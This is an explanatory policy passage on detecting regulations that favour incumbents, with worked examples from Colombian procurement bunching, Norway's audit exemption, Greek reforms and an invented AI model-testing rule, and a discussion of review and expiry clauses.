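Under the recommendation, a restriction is undue if it is greater than the public interest requires, given the feasible alternatives and their cost. This is very close to the definition of structural bias, but it covers only competition, so it would miss a loss to workers. The UK government's version includes a direct question about whether a measure raises costs for new suppliers relative to existing ones.

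The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) recommends starting with a quick screening, which officials without economic training can do, and doing a full assessment only if the screening raises serious concerns. It advises doing this well before the rule's text is nearly final.

Greece provides the best evidence that the checklist can lead to change. In 2013 an OECD team used it to examine 1,053 legal texts in four sectors. According to the OECD (2016), the team found 555 restrictions and made 329 recommendations, and the International Monetary Fund concluded that Greece had implemented 72% of the recommendations. But Greece's bailout lenders were demanding reforms at the time, and a government without that pressure might have ignored many of them.

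The team valued the reforms it could quantify at €5.2 billion, almost half of which came from extra spending in shops on Sundays. Greece's highest administrative court suspended the Sunday trading reform after some months. Evidence on the other reforms is thin but mostly encouraging. For example, unpublished research found that book prices fell by 14% on average after Greece ended fixed prices for most books.

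### How to estimate bunching

Once a rule is in force, data can replace forecasts. If the rule has a threshold, bunching may appear within a year or two. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) measured bunching in Colombian public procurement using records of more than 500,000 purchases.

A Colombian public body can make a small purchase by issuing a five-day invitation and choosing the lowest price. Purchases above a certain value need a more demanding procedure, and those above ten times that value generally need an open tender. Both thresholds depend on the body's budget and on the minimum wage, so they change every January. In 2024 the small-purchase threshold for bodies with the smallest budgets was 36.4 million pesos, or about $9,000.

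The method has five steps:

1. Divide each purchase's estimated value by the threshold that applied to that buyer in that year. A purchase of 35.3 million pesos under a threshold of 36.4 million becomes 0.97, and every buyer's threshold becomes 1.
2. Count the purchases in bins 1% wide, from half the threshold to one and a half times the threshold.
3. Set aside the bins from 5% below the threshold to 4% above it, where manipulation would distort the counts, and fit a smooth curve to the others. Extend the curve across the gap to estimate how many purchases each bin would contain if the threshold did not exist.
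4. For the five bins just below the threshold, subtract the curve's estimate c from the actual count n and add up the differences: B = (n₁ − c₁) + … + (n₅ − c₅).
5. Repeat the calculation on many random samples of buyers to see how much B varies.

The five bins below the small-purchase threshold held roughly 57,700 purchases, whereas the curve predicted about 8,100. The excess was 49,631, or 86% of the purchases in those bins. Below the tender threshold, the excess was 3,157, or 63%. The standard error of the larger figure, estimated from the random samples, was 2,076. Allowing for events that affect all buyers with similar budgets in the same year raises this error about fivefold, but the excess is still much too large to be due to chance.

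A peak can also appear because people like round numbers. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño repeated the test using the previous year's thresholds, and the peak disappeared. Consulting contracts, which need the same procedure at any value, showed no excess below the tender threshold. In Chile, which has similar rules, there was no bunching at one cut-off after the government abolished that cut-off in 2024. Some other purchases still showed small peaks even though the thresholds did not apply to them, so perhaps a tenth of the bunching reflects habit rather than avoidance.

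The shortfall in purchases between the small-purchase threshold and one and a half times its value accounts for only 31% of the excess below the threshold. If buyers had only trimmed purchases that were slightly too large, the shortfall would match the excess. Buyers may also have split larger purchases or moved purchases from other procedures, though the researchers found little sign of splitting.

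Bunching shows that parties are reacting to a threshold, but finding out who gains requires other data. In Colombia, 28.7% of the bunched small purchases went to a supplier the buyer used regularly, compared with 19.3% of purchases just above the threshold. Contracts bunched below the tender threshold attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7 just above it. The thresholds therefore seem to favour suppliers that buyers already know. But buyers choose which purchases to bunch, so the thresholds may not have caused all of these differences.

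### A threshold without bunching

In 2011 Norway began to let companies go without an auditor if their revenue was no more than 5 million kroner (about €500,000) and they stayed within limits on assets and staff. In *Adults in the room*, Lyngstadås and Mauritzen (2023) plotted companies' revenues before and after the change and saw no bunching below 5 million.

The incentive was probably too weak. An audit cost about 15,000 to 20,000 kroner, or at most 0.4% of revenue at the threshold. If a company makes 10% profit on its last sales, turning away 200,000 kroner of sales would cost it 20,000, as much as the audit. Only companies with revenue between 5 and 5.2 million would then gain by shrinking to the threshold, so any peak would be small. A Colombian official, by contrast, only had to write down a lower estimate.

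The researchers also judged bunching by eye rather than with a formal test. Their sample had 2,866 companies, all in business throughout 2005–2015, so they could easily have missed a small peak.

The exemption did change companies' behaviour. Those that dropped their auditor paid out an estimated 35,000 to 85,000 kroner more in dividends, which is more than the cost of an audit. The absence of bunching therefore does not show that a rule has no effect.

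### Other signs in the first years

Approval rates and waiting times can show a tilt in a licensing rule, but approval rates depend on whether analysts count by product or by firm. Suppose a large firm applies for 10 products and wins approval for 5, while 20 small firms apply for 50 flavours each and 10 of them win approval for a single flavour. The approval rate by product is 50% for the large firm and 1% for the small firms. The count by firm shows that half of the small firms have something to sell. Both figures are useful because one approved flavour may be enough to keep a small firm in business.

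Entry, exit and market concentration take longer to change. The records should start before lawmakers announce the rule, because parties often act ahead of the deadline. Colombia bans public bodies from awarding contracts without competition in the months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that in the two weeks before the ban, these awards were about three times their level in other years. Using those two weeks as the baseline would exaggerate the ban's effect.

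Share prices can react to a new rule within a day. Suppose a company's shares normally move in line with the market. On the day a government unexpectedly announces a rule, the market falls by 0.5% and the company's shares rise by 1.5%. Investors seem to think the rule has made the company 2% more valuable, which is $1 billion if it was worth $50 billion. If its smaller competitors' shares fall on the same day, investors probably expect the company to take some of those competitors' business. But investors can be wrong, other news may arrive on the same day, and the price will hardly move if everyone already expected the rule.

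### One AI rule and four developers

Suppose a government adopts this rule (the figures are invented). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must pay $5 million a year for outside testing and may not release a model until it passes. The developer must also be able to withdraw a released model within 24 hours. A public agency writes the tests for the first three years, then a committee of the developers that the rule covered when it took effect takes over.

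| Developer | Largest training run now | Yearly revenue or budget | Duties begin | Testing cost in two years | Testing cost in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed | 10^27 FLOP | $20 billion | At once | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Large open-weight | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion | At once | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Fast-growing start-up | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, growing fourfold a year | $100 million in two years, $2 billion in five | After about 10 months | 5% | 0.25% |
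| University laboratory | 10^24 FLOP, tripling every year on public computers | $20 million | After just over four years | None | 25% |

The start-up's burden starts heavy and shrinks if the company survives. The university has no burden at first but eventually must spend a quarter of its budget on testing. The government could help pay for the tests, as with a small company's drug trials.

| Question | First day | After two years | After five years |
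|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The two large developers | The two large developers and the start-up | All four |
| Who is exempt? | The start-up and the university | The university | Nobody |
| Who writes the tests? | The agency | The agency | The two large developers |

The last row shows a problem that doesn't appear in the costs, which is that after three years two established companies will write the tests their competitors must pass. Swapping the parties' positions shows why this is hard to defend. If the start-up and the university wrote the tests, the large developers would surely object that competitors should not control their releases, and the same objection applies to the actual rule.

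The duty to withdraw a model is easier to justify, although in practice it stops the open-weight developer from publishing weights. If the two large developers swapped business models, the reason for the duty would still hold, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a greater risk whoever released it. But the duty may go further than its purpose requires. The government could let a developer publish weights after the model passed a stricter test, which would protect the public about as well if the test was good enough.

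Now suppose the rule has been in force for three years. The large developers have submitted ten models and nine have passed. The start-up has submitted four and two have passed. The start-up waited 90 days on average for a result, compared with 45 days for the large developers. Before calling this a bias against small companies, an analyst should look at how long the large developers waited for their first results. If that was also about 90 days, the delay comes from inexperience with the tests, and clearer instructions for first-time applicants might remove most of it.

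Suppose the start-up then closes. If the market shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, the HHI was 4,600. If the start-up's customers divide between the other two firms in proportion to their size, the HHI rises to about 5,560. It would not change if the university stopped training models, because the university sells nothing. It also would not change if the open-weight developer stopped releasing its weights but kept its customers. To detect that loss, the agency would have to count open releases as well.

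Share prices would help little here, because the start-up and the university have no publicly traded shares and the large developers may belong to groups with many other businesses.

### Too few developers for statistics

Bunching estimates need a lot of data. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested a similar method for detecting criminals who split up bank transfers to stay below a bank's secret alert threshold. In simulations, the method worked with 50,000 observations when criminals split up 0.5% of transactions. When they split up only 0.1%, it failed with 50,000 but usually worked with 250,000. (The researchers also tried it on real data from a Danish bank and found no sign of splitting.) The AI frontier may have only a dozen developers and a few dozen models, far fewer observations than in these simulations.

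A small sample can still reveal a very large effect. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had only four presidential election years to compare with ten other years, so they calculated the effect of the contracting ban for each of the 1,001 ways to choose four years out of fourteen. The real election years gave the most extreme result, a 95% fall during the ban. If the ban had no effect, those years would give the most extreme result only about once in a thousand times.

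The invented AI rule has the same numbers, since four of the fourteen submissions came from the start-up. Three submissions failed, two of them the start-up's. Of the 1,001 ways to choose four of the fourteen submissions, 176 include at least two of the failures, so the start-up would do at least this badly by luck about 18% of the time. If all three failures had been the start-up's, the figure would be about 1%.

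Even that would overstate the evidence, because the four submissions come from one company and may share the same weaknesses. With only three companies submitting models, one of them must have the worst record.

With numbers this small, it is more useful to study individual cases closely. The agency could ask two teams of testers to assess the same model independently, but tell only one of them who made it. A difference in one case might be chance, but a repeated difference would suggest that the name affects the result. With only three failed submissions, an independent reviewer could also read the file on each one.

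Exits need the same care, because a start-up covered by the rule may close for unrelated reasons, such as investors withdrawing or a poor model. Comparing it with similar developers below the threshold helps, but those developers may be gaining customers from the covered ones, as small French firms gained from lower wages. The comparison would then exaggerate how much the rule harmed the start-up.

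Parties can also manipulate the measures. An agency that has to report short waiting times can start counting only when it declares an application complete. Developers can submit weak applications to make the agency look too strict, or withdraw a model just before it fails. Measuring time from the first submission and counting withdrawals make this harder.

Colombian law allows buyers to increase a contract by up to half after awarding it. Of the contracts bunched below the tender threshold, 46.2% ended up above it. An auditor who checked only the original estimates would have found that they complied.

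### Review dates, indexed thresholds and expiry clauses

Detecting a tilt does not lead to correction unless someone has to act on the findings. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to review existing rules that significantly affect many small entities, and to keep, improve or repeal them. *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, concludes that this requirement has largely failed in more than 40 years. It attributes the failure to vague definitions, the small number of rules covered and the lack of consequences for agencies that do nothing. Because the review covers only rules with significant effects, an agency that wrongly certifies a rule as harmless can later exclude it from review too, so the rules that most need review may never receive it.

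A better review clause would set a date, list the data the agency must collect from the first day, and specify a result that requires a response. The invented AI rule could require the agency to publish waiting times every year, much as the FRONTIER Act would require GAO to study the market for verifiers. If first-time applicants waited more than 30 days longer than others, the agency would have 90 days to change its procedure or publish a reason for the gap. With so few applicants, the gap will sometimes exceed 30 days by chance, so requiring an explanation is safer than changing the rule automatically.

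Reviews make a rule less predictable. A developer that builds its testing system around today's requirements may have to rebuild it after the review. Regulators can limit this uncertainty by announcing the review's date and criteria in advance and by giving developers a year to adapt to any change.

Indexing ties a threshold to something that moves, such as prices or the minimum wage, so that drift does not gradually change whom the threshold covers. It does not prevent avoidance. Colombia's thresholds rise with the minimum wage every year, and buyers adjusted to each new threshold. Indexing also makes thresholds harder to predict. The yearly adjustment in Colombia ranged from 3.5% to 23%, and buyers learned the new figure only in December.

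In the AI example, suppose the threshold tripled every year. The university would never reach it, and the start-up would reach it after just over four years instead of 10 months, when it could more easily afford the tests. But the start-up's largest model after two years, at 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, would not be tested, although the original rule would have covered it. The government could avoid this trade-off by keeping the threshold fixed and paying for small developers' tests.

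An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The parties that benefit from the rule then have to win a new vote, whereas without the clause they only need to block a repeal. An expiry clause also creates more uncertainty than a review does. Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a safety laboratory that will last ten years. The laboratory costs $3 million per year of use, but $10 million per year if the rule ends after three years and the developer has no other need for it. The developer may hire temporary consultants instead, and the public may get worse testing. Protection could also lapse because lawmakers run out of time, even if most of them want to keep it.

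Lawmakers can avoid much of this by letting only the special treatment expire. An end date for the old coal plants' exemption would have left the pollution limits in place. In the AI rule, control over the tests could return from the committee to the agency after two years unless lawmakers renewed the committee's role. The duty to test would continue either way.
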